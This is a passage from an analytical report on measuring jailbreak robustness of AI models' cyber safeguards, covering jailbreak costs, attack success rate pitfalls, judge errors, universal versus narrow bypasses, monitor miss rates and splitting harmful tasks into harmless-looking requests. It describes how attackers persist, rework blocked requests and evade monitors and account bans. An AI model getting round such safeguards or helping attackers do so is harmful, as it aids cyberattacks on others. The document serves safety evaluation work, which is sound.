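The dollar figures cover queries, but not building the software or replacing accounts that the developer bans. They are calculated for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI expects its prices to be used to compare models, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that they are not market prices. But the announcement also says that a simple web search can turn up some of the building blocks in about 15 minutes, so a skilled programmer might not need long to build similar tools.

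FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate or useful to an attacker. Automated graders looked for detailed, relevant content. In a sample of answers that people also marked, the graders never wrongly counted a cyber refusal as a success, but they missed about 11% of the real successes. Cyber jailbreaks may therefore be slightly cheaper than the figures suggest, at least by this standard of success. The test also used written answers to single requests, with at most one scripted follow-up, whereas a real attack usually takes many steps.

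### Why GPT-5.6 Sol passed one test and failed another

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, yet AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round, often within hours. At $150 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, far less than FAR.AI's $14,000.

Much of the difference comes from how they searched. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and didn't adapt them after a refusal, whereas AISI's testers could study a refusal, change their approach and try again. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's head, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his organisation deliberately didn't run the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run across so many combinations. They add that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

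AISI's inside information probably also made the search faster. OpenAI gave AISI's testers the exact wording of the policy, the reasoning of the model that checks answers, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. The testers could see which check had stopped an answer and why, so they could learn more from each failure than an ordinary user, who may see only that the answer has stopped. OpenAI doesn't report how long the same team took without this access.

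The two organisations didn't test quite the same system either. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, just after its launch, when OpenAI had already improved the safeguards in response to AISI's findings. This may explain part of the contrast.

OpenAI's own automated search gives a third figure for the same model. It used 700,000 GPU hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 each. But that sum covers the whole campaign, and OpenAI doesn't say how much it had spent when it found the first universal jailbreak. The effort for GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks like a day's wages, more than $14,000 or up to $1 million. None of these figures is wrong, but each depends on who searched and how, so no single figure is the price of breaking the model.

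### What the price means to an attacker

An attacker pays to find a jailbreak once and may then use it many times. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's network cost $168 without safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak for a model like this cost $14,000 and didn't reduce the model's skill. The jailbreak would cost more than 80 times as much as a single attack, but if it were used for 100 attacks, it would add $140 to each.

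The price per attack also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. If the developer noticed the jailbreak and blocked it after ten attacks, the group would have paid $1,400 for each. So a developer can make attacks more expensive by blocking jailbreaks faster, even if they remain just as easy to find. The time it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't reflect this, so reports should also include the time it takes to block one.

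A low price for a jailbreak is more worrying than a high price is reassuring. A cost of $24, or even $954, would hardly deter anyone who could afford the attack. A cost of $14,000 would probably make a hobbyist give up, but a criminal group might treat it as an ordinary business expense and could recover some of it by selling access to others.

### What a report of effort has to state

Successful and failed searches put limits on different things.

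| Result | What it limits | Whose effort it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Universal cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours | The average is probably between 1.6 and 237 hours | Expert teams with AISI's experience and access |
| No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in 1,000 hours | The average is probably above 333 hours | People like those in the bounty, working as they did |
| Universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for an estimated $206 | The cheapest method costs about this much in queries, or less | Anybody with similar software |
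| No universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's test | The average is probably above $14,000 | Attackers who use fixed combinations of known techniques |

If testers find a jailbreak, attackers with better methods and the same access should need no more effort on average. A failed search is evidence only about the effort needed by people who search in the same way, as AISI's results for GPT-5.6 showed. A developer that cites hours without a jailbreak as proof of a safeguard's strength therefore has to show that the testers were at least as capable as the attackers it worries about.

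Total hours are too crude to measure a safeguard. Testers should report how many hours each participant worked, since a total of 1,000 hours could mean ten experts working 100 hours each or 1,000 newcomers working one hour each. They should also state when they started counting. If a team spent 300 hours developing a method on an older model and six hours adapting it to a new one, six hours is the right figure for an attacker who already has the method, and 306 is closer for one who doesn't, so readers need both.

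Interpreting the hours or dollars also requires knowing the team's rule for stopping. If a team always stops at its first jailbreak, its total is a time to jailbreak. But if it works for a fixed month and finds four, the result is a rate, and the team may have found the first on the second day. If the developer changed the safeguards during that month, the hours before and after each change were spent on different systems, so their sum doesn't measure any one of them.

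A tester who reports an attack's price in dollars should list what it includes: queries, computing, wages, software and replacement accounts. The attackers' inside information matters as much as the money. AISI could measure the value of that information by giving two similar teams the same safeguards and deadline, and letting only one see what the classifiers flagged.

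## Whether attack success rates measure what they are taken to measure

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate (ASR) rather than hours or dollars. The ASR is the share of attack attempts judged successful, under a stated set of requests, attempts and judging rules. The tester makes several choices that change the rate without changing the model or the jailbreak, so a low rate may be weaker evidence of a strong safeguard than readers tend to assume.

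Suppose a tester applies one jailbreak to four requests and sends each of them five times.

| Request | Answers without a refusal | Detailed, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Write ransomware | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Develop an exploit for a named flaw | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Write a convincing phishing email | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Explain how a firewall works | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The tester could report any of these success rates from the same 20 answers:

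| Requests included | What counts as a success | How the five attempts combine | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No refusal | One success is enough | 75% |
| All four | No refusal | At least three must succeed | 50% |
| All four | No refusal | Every attempt counts separately | 45% |
| All four | Detailed, correct answer | One success is enough | 50% |
| All but the firewall | Detailed, correct answer | One success is enough | 33% |
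| All but the firewall | Detailed, correct answer | Every attempt counts separately | 7% |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the 75% includes an exploit that doesn't work and an explanation found in any textbook. Readers also can't tell from the 7% that a patient attacker did get the phishing email.

The number of attempts can matter more than anything else when one success is enough. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, then

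chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading here, because researchers often report the share of requests that eventually worked rather than the share of attacks that did.

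### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goal, what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as success. They argue that comparing two rates is justified if both the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity).

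One of the cases Chouldechova and colleagues discuss fails the first condition. A paper introducing a new jailbreak method reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an established method on the same model. The researchers generated 392 answers to each request with the new method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one answer with the established method. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the new method could have won by a wide margin even if its individual attempts were no better. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't establish that.

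They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, 50 times each, at a setting that made its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts. The judges used to score the answers were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but barely beating repetition is little evidence that an attack is clever.

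Two models with the same average success rate on a single attempt can differ greatly after many attempts. Suppose two requests each work 20% of the time on model A, while on model B one works 40% of the time and the other never works. Both models have an average single-attempt success rate of 20%. After 49 attempts at each request, an attacker has almost certainly succeeded with both requests on model A, but with only one on model B. The average alone therefore doesn't show how many of the requests would eventually work for a persistent attacker.

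The second condition can fail because of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests from the set of 160 that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly acceptable in two. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence about a model's safety. Cyber requests are especially prone to this problem because many that sound alarming are part of a defender's ordinary work.

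It can also fail because of the judge, which is usually another language model. If *α* is the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of successes the judge catches) × *α* + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − *α*)

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and the judge grades 80% of answers correctly on each. On the first model, it recognizes 76% of the successes but also counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it recognizes 90% of the successes but counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks weaker, although the two are equally robust and the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook one Claude model's distinctive way of answering safely for a harmful answer. A tester therefore needs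 to check the judge separately on each model.

### How much the judge and the attempts matter in practice

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured these effects across eight kinds of attack, three small open-weight models and 50 harmful requests. They used three judges. The first counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was.

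The judges disagreed most about attacks that translate the request into a less common language. The phrase-matching judge gave these attacks a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while the language model gave them 2.7%, the lowest. The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 had just translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal but also no help.

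Another experiment changed the number of answers each attack was allowed per request. An attack that rewrites the request had succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers, while an attack that uses a fictional scenario had succeeded 32% of the time with one. When each was allowed up to five, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the fictional scenario 66%. The change in attempts may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one.

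The researchers then sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judges had reported a success rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, they reported 100%, 80% and 50%. Some of this rise may come from the judges' mistakes, which also accumulate. A judge that wrongly passes 1% of failed answers has a 63% chance of passing at least one of 100 such answers. But Nguyen and colleagues also looked through the answers themselves and informally estimated that about 42% of the requests had succeeded at least once. A model that refuses a request the first time may therefore answer it if asked again.

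This evidence comes from small models without a commercial product's classifiers and account monitoring, and the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary by chance. Chance can hardly explain a gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, but it could explain some of the smaller differences. The effects may differ in size on frontier models, but testers should still plot success against the number of attempts, so that readers can see what an attacker gains by persisting. On a commercial product, the curve should stop where the developer would probably ban the account.

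### Variation across an attack's settings

Many attacks have settings, such as the choice of template or the number of rounds of revision, and may work far better with some settings than with others. Researchers often publish the success rate for only one combination of settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes two further measures that use the results for every combination tested.

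The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the gap between the best rate and the average rate, as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is zero if every combination works equally well, and close to one if only a few work at all. Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one combination succeeded:

UC = (requests that any combination unlocked) / (all requests tested)

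Suppose a tester tries three versions of an attack on ten requests. Version A unlocks requests 1 to 6, version B unlocks 1, 2 and 7, and version C unlocks 1, 8 and 9. Their success rates are 60%, 30% and 30%, with a mean of 40%, so

VSM = (60 − 40) / 60 = 0.33

Together they unlock every request except the tenth, so UC is 90%. A reader who saw only the headline figure of 60% would overestimate how well a typical version works and underestimate how many requests are vulnerable.

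Maple and colleagues found large effects of both kinds. They tested two attacks on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests.

| Attack and model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic revision, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Automatic revision, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Encoding, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
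| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

Union coverage was 18 to 33 percentage points above the best single rate. The last row is perhaps the most important for a defender, because a model that looks fairly safe at 17% is vulnerable on 43% of the requests.

One argument for reporting the best rate is that attackers will use the best version. Maple and colleagues agree that this rate correctly describes the strongest single version, but reply that an attacker can also switch to another version when that one fails. This is true, but union coverage also gives the attacker more attempts. For the encoding attack, the researchers ran 36 combinations once each, so every request had 36 chances. Running the best combination 36 times might also have unlocked many more requests than running it once. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from using different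 combinations rather than from making more attempts.

Both measures also depend on which versions the tester includes. Adding a fourth version that never worked to the example would lower the mean to 30% and raise VSM to 0.5, although the attack would be no less dangerous. UC can rise but never fall as the tester adds versions. So neither measure can rank two attacks fairly unless the tester explores their settings to a similar extent.

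### The MLCommons benchmark and the need for a baseline

Two of the same researchers also worked on a much larger project to standardise these tests. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released the first full version in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, describe how it sends each harmful request to a model twice, once in plain words and once inside a jailbreak. The same judge grades both answers. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

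Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Plain requests, sent without a jailbreak, provide a baseline. Without it, a tester could blame a jailbreak for answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose two models each give unsafe answers to 20% of jailbroken requests, but the first gives them to 2% of plain requests and the second to 20%. The jailbreaks have greatly weakened the first model's safeguards. They haven't raised the second model's rate of unsafe answers, so its developer should improve the ordinary refusals first.

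MLCommons tested eight open-weight models on the benchmark's 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbroken ones, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but it was negative for three of the five larger ones, which gave unsafe answers less often to the jailbroken requests than to the plain ones.

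A negative gap may mean that the model has learned to recognise jailbreaks, which would be good news. But the model may also have failed to decode the disguised request, or the judge may have failed to decode a disguised answer. A model that is safe only because it can't decode a request could become less safe as it becomes more capable. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart.

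The baseline has its own weaknesses. Each kind of harm has only 192 plain answers, from 24 requests put to eight models. The 1.56% baseline for violent crime is three unsafe answers, so one more or fewer would change it by a third. MLCommons also chose requests that at least two models in a screening test had answered unsafely and most of the others had handled safely. This leaves room for a jailbreak to make a difference, but the rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

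The judge is a bigger problem. In a check against human labels, it rated 16.4% of the harmful answers safe and 37.9% of the safe answers harmful. If it had misjudged safe answers that often throughout the benchmark, it would have rated at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe even if none were. It rated 18.65% unsafe under attack, so it must have misjudged safe answers much less often there. The answers in the check were probably harder to grade than most. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct the results, and the true gap could be smaller or larger than 7.57 points.

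The benchmark provides little evidence about cyber safeguards. It has no separate category for cyberattacks among its 11 kinds of harm. Akka's *Hazard reference*, a software vendor's guide to an earlier version of MLCommons' categories, puts hacking and cybercrime under non-violent crime, together with fraud. Unsafe answers in that category rose from 8.85% to 20.45% under attack, but MLCommons doesn't report how many of the category's 24 requests concerned hacking. The benchmark also excludes attacks that take several turns, models that use tools and, in this first version, closed commercial products, and these omissions matter more in cyber than in most subjects.

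### Why a compliant answer is a poor sign of success in cyber

In some subjects, the model's answer is harmful in itself, as with a hateful leaflet. Exploit code is harmful only if it works on the target, and a judge may not be able to tell whether it does just by reading it.

A cyberattack also takes many steps. OpenAI says that serious help with one takes dozens to hundreds of turns, in which the model tries something, looks at the result and tries again. A success rate for single answers can't show whether the model would finish the attack, because that also depends on what happens after a block. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and a jailbreak has an independent 95% chance of getting past the safeguards at each one. If the first block ends the attempt, the attacker finishes 0.6% of the time. If the attacker can resend any blocked request, the attack takes about 105 requests on average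 and nearly always finishes.

OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only a single task because, if each turn needs a separate jailbreak, the attacker's effort would "increase exponentially". That would be true if one failure sent the attacker back to the start or got their account banned. If they can keep their progress and try again, the effort rises roughly in proportion to the number of steps. How fast the developer bans accounts may therefore matter as much as how often the classifier catches a request.

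Counting completed tasks avoids much of the problem. A tester gives the jailbroken model vulnerable software and the tools to work on it, then checks whether the exploit works. The result reflects every block and retry along the way, and an automated test replaces the judge's opinion. The tester can also measure retained capability, which is how well the jailbroken model performs compared with the same model without the jailbreak.

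Completing benchmark tasks does not show that a model can carry out a real attack. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the tasks on CyberGym, but OpenAI found that it could not complete an attack on a hardened target by itself.

### What OpenAI's CyberGym test isolates

OpenAI used completed tasks to assess the best universal jailbreak from its automated search against GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported four results but gave no figure for two combinations.

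| | Blocking off | Blocking on, at first | Blocking on, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the jailbreak | 83.6% | Not stated | Not stated |
| With the jailbreak | 83.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The comparison between 83.6% and 83.0% isolates the jailbreak's effect on the model's skill and shows that the model retained about 99% of its capability. It doesn't show how well the jailbreak overcame the model's trained refusals, because the model solved at least as many tasks without the jailbreak. Either those refusals seldom applied to these tasks or OpenAI had removed them for the comparison, and OpenAI doesn't say which.

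The jailbreak and the tasks were the same, so the fall in the success rate from 83.0% to 10.0% isolates the effect of blocking on this jailbreak. The safeguards that OpenAI switched on prevented about seven-eighths of the successes. This is much better evidence than a count of refused prompts, because the model had hundreds of chances to get something useful past the safeguards.

The 10.0% should be compared with the ordinary model's score with blocking on and no jailbreak, because some CyberGym tasks may look enough like ordinary debugging for the classifiers to allow them. If the model could solve 8% of the tasks under those conditions, the jailbreak would have added only two percentage points, whereas it would have added all ten if the model could solve none. OpenAI could settle this by running that test. The result would also help show how often the safeguards interrupt people doing similar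 work for legitimate reasons.

The fall from 10.0% to zero isolates the effect of the repairs on an attack that OpenAI already had. It shows that the engineers could stop this jailbreak, and may also show that they could stop similar ones. But they had studied the attack before they designed the repairs, and a classifier that had learned to recognise only this one prompt would also have reduced the success rate to zero.

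A developer could better estimate how well its repairs will work against new attacks by withholding some jailbreaks from its engineers. Suppose it has 20, shows the engineers 10 and uses the other 10 only for testing. If the repairs stop all 10 known jailbreaks but only 3 of the hidden ones, the engineers have mostly fixed individual prompts. If the repairs stop 9 of the hidden ones, they probably fix a broader weakness. The hidden jailbreaks should come from different testers, since one team's attacks often resemble each other. Even then, the test wouldn't cover attackers who study the repaired system and adapt to it.

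### When a success rate is good enough

Success rates have practical advantages. Software can send a few hundred requests and grade the answers at little cost, and a developer can repeat the test after every update. Maple and colleagues know the rate's weaknesses but keep it because it is widely used, easy to understand and suitable for comparison with older work. Searching for completed tasks takes far longer, so it makes sense to use the quicker test first. OpenAI first checked whether each jailbreak sent in by outside testers produced prohibited answers to several requests, then ran longer tests such as CyberGym. But the first test may screen out an attack that hides inside ordinary work, as the request to fix code did in the Fable 5 affair.

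Success rates work best for tracking one system under fixed conditions. If a developer tests a model before and after an update with the same requests, jailbreaks, number of attempts and judge, most of the choices that distort comparisons between studies stay constant. The judge's mistakes also matter less if it makes them equally often in both tests. A change in the style or length of the model's answers could alter the judge's error rate, so the developer should recheck a sample by hand.

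The test also has to be large enough. If the rate is about 20% and the tester sends 50 different requests once each, the margin of error is roughly 11 percentage points either way, and with 264 requests it is about 5 points. In either case, a fall from 20% to 17% would be weak evidence of improvement unless the tester ran the test several times or compared the results request by request.

Testers often change the conditions from one test to the next. MLCommons measured a gap of 19.8 points with an earlier version of its benchmark and 7.57 with the new one. The drop is not clear evidence of improvement, because MLCommons also changed the models, requests, attacks and judge, and the smaller models in the new version had a gap of about 21 points. OpenAI is still revising its own test of jailbreaks against the model alone, and describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

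Even under fixed conditions, a rise in the success rate is more informative than a fall. If the rate rises after an update, the update has probably weakened something. A fall is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be stronger in general or the developer may have trained them on the attacks in the test. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly for this reason. A developer tracking its own system can't do that, but it can keep the prompts out of training and add new attacks in a separate set, so that results on the original set remain comparable over time.

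Testing under fixed conditions can also help compare companies, as FAR.AI's stable ranking suggests, but it can't rank two models that both stop every attack in the set.

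## How much a jailbreak's breadth matters for cyberattacks

Evaluators focus mostly on universal jailbreaks, and both industry severity scales add points for breadth. For cyberattacks, this makes sense only if an attacker needs a technique that works on many requests. Evaluators also disagree about how many requests a universal jailbreak has to unlock.

### How many requests make a jailbreak universal

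Timm and colleagues, who ran FAR.AI's tests, call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a subject (75%). It works on a request only if the answer contains at least half the harmful details on a checklist. Half of the requests state a plainly harmful aim. The other half ask for technical material with little legitimate use, and in cyber they cover malware, stolen credentials, data theft, denial of service, network intrusion and privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system than an account should have).

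In Anthropic's classifier tests, Cunningham and colleagues called a jailbreak technique high-risk if it produced good answers to more than five of eight questions. They called it universal only if it answered all eight with at least half the marks of an unguarded model. Against the four versions of the classifiers, from oldest to newest, testers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 high-risk techniques, but only 4, 1, 0 and 0 universal ones. The questions were about weapons, where one detailed answer may contain much of the dangerous information. The universal standard was not designed for cyberattacks, which need many answers in sequence.

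OpenAI first runs a quick test of a jailbreak technique, but it doesn't publish how many requests the technique must unlock. It then tries the technique on long hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, because it most wants to block techniques that keep working while the model acts over many turns.

AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every query supplied, but AISI may have been willing to call a weaker technique universal. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the updated version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

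Suppose a new technique works on about 70% of cyber requests. The results below are invented, and the eight-question test replaces Anthropic's questions with cyber ones.

| Standard | Invented result | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI: at least 54 of 72 requests | 50 of 72 | No |
| Anthropic's high-risk standard: more than five of eight questions | 6 of 8, each with over half marks | Yes |
| Anthropic's universal standard: all eight questions | 6 of 8 | No |
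| OpenAI's first step: several requests | 4 of 5 | Probably |
| OpenAI's second step: long tasks | 30 of 100 tasks finished | OpenAI states no pass mark |
| AISI's result on GPT-5.5: every query supplied | 14 of 20 | No |

Two companies could truthfully describe the same technique in different ways, one reporting that testers found a high-risk jailbreak and the other reporting no universal jailbreak. Chance also affects the results, especially in small tests. If a technique works on 70% of all possible questions and the tester draws eight at random, there is about a 55% chance that it will work on at least six of them.

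The standards for a good answer differ too. FAR.AI requires an answer to cover half of the items on its checklist, while Anthropic requires half of what an unguarded model achieves. If an unguarded model covered only 60% of a checklist, an answer covering 40% would pass under Anthropic's standard but fail under FAR.AI's.

### OpenAI's argument for breadth

OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because an attack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and needing a new bypass for each one would make the model's work worse and multiply the attacker's effort. As a rough indication of length, AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol finished it in 7 of 10 attempts.

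The argument depends on how many turns the safeguards would actually block. Let *R* be the hours needed to find one reusable jailbreak, *h* the hours needed for each single-turn bypass, and *b* the number of turns that would otherwise be blocked. Separate bypasses cost more when

*b* × *h* > *R*

Suppose a universal jailbreak takes *R* = 200 hours to find and each separate bypass takes *h* = 4 hours. If the safeguards would block 100 turns, separate bypasses take 400 hours, so the universal jailbreak is faster. If they would block only 10, separate bypasses take 40 hours, and the attacker has little reason to look for a universal jailbreak. The two approaches take the same time at 50 blocked turns.

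The loss of quality can hurt an attacker more than the lost hours. Suppose that disguising a request spoils the model's work 2% of the time, and that one spoiled turn ruins the attack. The attack would survive 100 disguised turns about 13% of the time and 10 turns about 82% of the time. An attacker who can spot a bad answer and ask again would have much better odds.

*b* may be far smaller than the total number of turns, because many turns in a prohibited operation could look like permitted work. OpenAI's policy allows debugging, security education and human-led searches for flaws. It prohibits long autonomous searches, and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. OpenAI doesn't report how many turns of a typical attack its safeguards would stop, so nobody outside the company can tell which side of the break-even point a real attacker would be on.

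OpenAI defines a universal jailbreak by the variety of requests it unlocks, but its argument also makes breadth across turns important, because a long attack needs a technique that keeps working from one turn to the next. A technique that unlocked only the search for software flaws, but did so for 300 turns, would be much more useful than one that unlocked a single answer each on malware, phishing and network intrusion before the developer banned the account. FAR.AI's test measures variety, since it scores answers to separate requests rather than long tasks. OpenAI's long benchmarks are a better test of whether a technique lasts.

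### What the monitor's misses imply

OpenAI's figures for its monitor, the classifiers and safety reasoner that check each conversation, help to show why a lasting technique is so valuable. In cyber the monitor caught 80.6% of a set of high-risk examples and missed 19.4%. Suppose an attack needs three harmful steps, and the monitor's misses are independent of each other. The chance that all three get through is

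0.194 × 0.194 × 0.194 = 0.7%

The same calculation gives about 0.014% for biology, where the monitor caught 94.8%. For a cyberattack with ten harmful steps, the chance falls to about one in 13 million.

If one technique gets past the monitor at every step of an attack, the number of steps doesn't change the attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 19.4% chance of having such a technique has the same chance of completing three steps as a hundred.

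The truth is probably somewhere in between, but even a few lasting techniques would greatly raise the chance that an attacker gets several steps through. Suppose 5% of attackers have a technique that the monitor never catches, while the others get each step through 15.2% of the time, independently. The monitor still misses 19.4% of steps on average, but the chance that an attacker gets three steps through is 5.3%. That is about seven times what it would be if all misses were independent, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% with the lasting technique.

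OpenAI's detailed figures suggest that the monitor's two checks tend to miss the same cyber examples. The monitor caught 74.9% of the cyber examples by checking the prompt and 79.8% by checking the model's answer. If the two checks missed examples independently, the monitor would catch about 95% overall. It caught 80.6%, so nearly every example that got past the answer check must also have got past the prompt check. In biology, only about half did. This reading assumes that the overall figure counts an example as caught if either check catches it, which OpenAI doesn't state. Two checks on one exchange are also more likely to fail together than checks on two separate steps of an attack.

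These percentages don't estimate how the monitor performs on real traffic, because OpenAI deliberately made the set hard. It combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real use, conversations OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI hadn't seen in use. The monitor might catch more than 80.6% of ordinary misuse, which is often less ambiguous, but a much smaller share of misuse by someone who studies the monitor and adapts. The figure also excludes the model's own refusals and any account bans. It applies to the safeguards on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI has since done more work on the refusal training for Astra.

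An attacker who reworded and resent every blocked request would need about 15 requests on average to get three steps through, and account monitoring could find the roughly 12 that were blocked. A technique that got past the monitor at every step would leave no blocked requests to find, so breadth may matter as much for avoiding a ban as for getting the answers.

### When a narrow jailbreak is enough

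Anthropic also treats a narrow jailbreak as limiting the attacker, but a single output can be dangerous if it reveals a serious flaw in widely used software. One of the three catastrophes in OpenAI's cyber threat model is a flaw of this kind, which would let an attack spread by itself from one machine to another. The others are an intrusion into industrial control systems and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking.

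OpenAI reports that outside testing of GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered serious, previously unknown software flaws, including one that let users with read-only access change and delete data in a widely deployed database system. A criminal could sell such a finding or build an attack around it without further help from the model.

This objection is strongest for a group that already has most of the skills it needs. OpenAI says that existing attackers, such as mid-tier states and cybercrime groups, are limited by skill, staff time, hardware and money. If a group can break into networks but can't find new flaws, a jailbreak that unlocks only the search for flaws gives it the skill it lacks. A novice would need help with nearly everything, so a narrow jailbreak would be much less useful to them. But finding even a single flaw may take hundreds of turns, so the group would still need a technique that kept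 working that long, or many attempts.

A team could also prepare a different bypass for each stage of an attack. In its calculation, OpenAI assumes a new bypass for every turn, but a narrow jailbreak might work for a whole stage, such as writing malware. If an attack had ten stages and each bypass took 15 hours to find, finding all ten would take 150 hours, less than the 200 hours for the universal jailbreak in the earlier example. Together the ten would cover the whole attack, as a universal jailbreak would, although a rater who saw them separately might call each one narrow.

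A set of ten narrow bypasses is more fragile than a single broad one. Suppose the developer has an independent 10% chance of finding and blocking each technique before the attack is over. One technique would survive 90% of the time, but all ten would survive only about 35% of the time. The attackers would need spares, and switching techniques in the middle of a task might disrupt the model's work. Preparing a set is probably realistic for a well-funded team, but less so for moderately skilled individuals and small groups with few resources, who attack many poorly protected systems. OpenAI wants to stop these attackers too.

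### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the work can be split into parts that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to measure this kind of misuse. It cites a report on people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. Requests for help with a cover letter or interview preparation are ordinary on their own, and only the whole series pointed to fraud.

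Brown and colleagues wanted questions that safeguarded models refuse, that weak open-weight models get wrong, and that strong models can answer when they don't refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates, and about 1% passed all the filters. The main tests used 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the attacker's success rate with the strong model minus the weak model's success rate alone. This is close to the difference between *S*, what an attacker achieves with the safeguarded model, and *T*, what an attacker achieves with the best alternative.

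OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, so it answered only 1.3% correctly. The best conventional jailbreak they tried raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions into harmless-looking parts raised it to 45.3% with an existing method and 50.6% with the researchers' improved version.

The rise from 1.3% exaggerates how much splitting helped. If each question had four options, an attacker could score 25% by guessing, and splitting added about 26 percentage points to that. The margin of error is also roughly 14 points either way, because there were only 50 questions. Even so, splitting clearly got useful information out of a model that refused the original questions.

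The drawbacks of splitting give OpenAI's argument some support. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts. Splitting also made models less accurate on questions they would have answered whole. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less often, conventional jailbreaks did better than splitting. An attacker would therefore gain most from splitting when safeguards are strong, which is also when a universal jailbreak would be hardest to find.

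Brown and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognise the parts of a split request. They measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. An existing safety classifier scored 71% on ordinary jailbreaks and 60% on split requests. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 89% and 76%.

Looking at each user's history helped more. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model judge them together, which raised that model's score from 71% to 86%. Attackers could still hide harmful requests among many harmless ones, and catching these attackers meant flagging many more innocent users. The method also depends on the developer being able to link all of a person's requests, which is difficult if the person has several accounts.

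These figures come from biology questions and models from 2025, so they can't be used as estimates for cyber. Splitting could be easier in cyber because an attack already consists of separate steps, many of which resemble a defender's ordinary work. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal flaws it had refused to look for just by asking it to fix code. Splitting could also be harder, because someone attacking a live network has to respond to what happens at each step, whereas the answers to a split biology question only have to be put together. An attacker who hid the purpose from the model would have to do more of the planning without its help.

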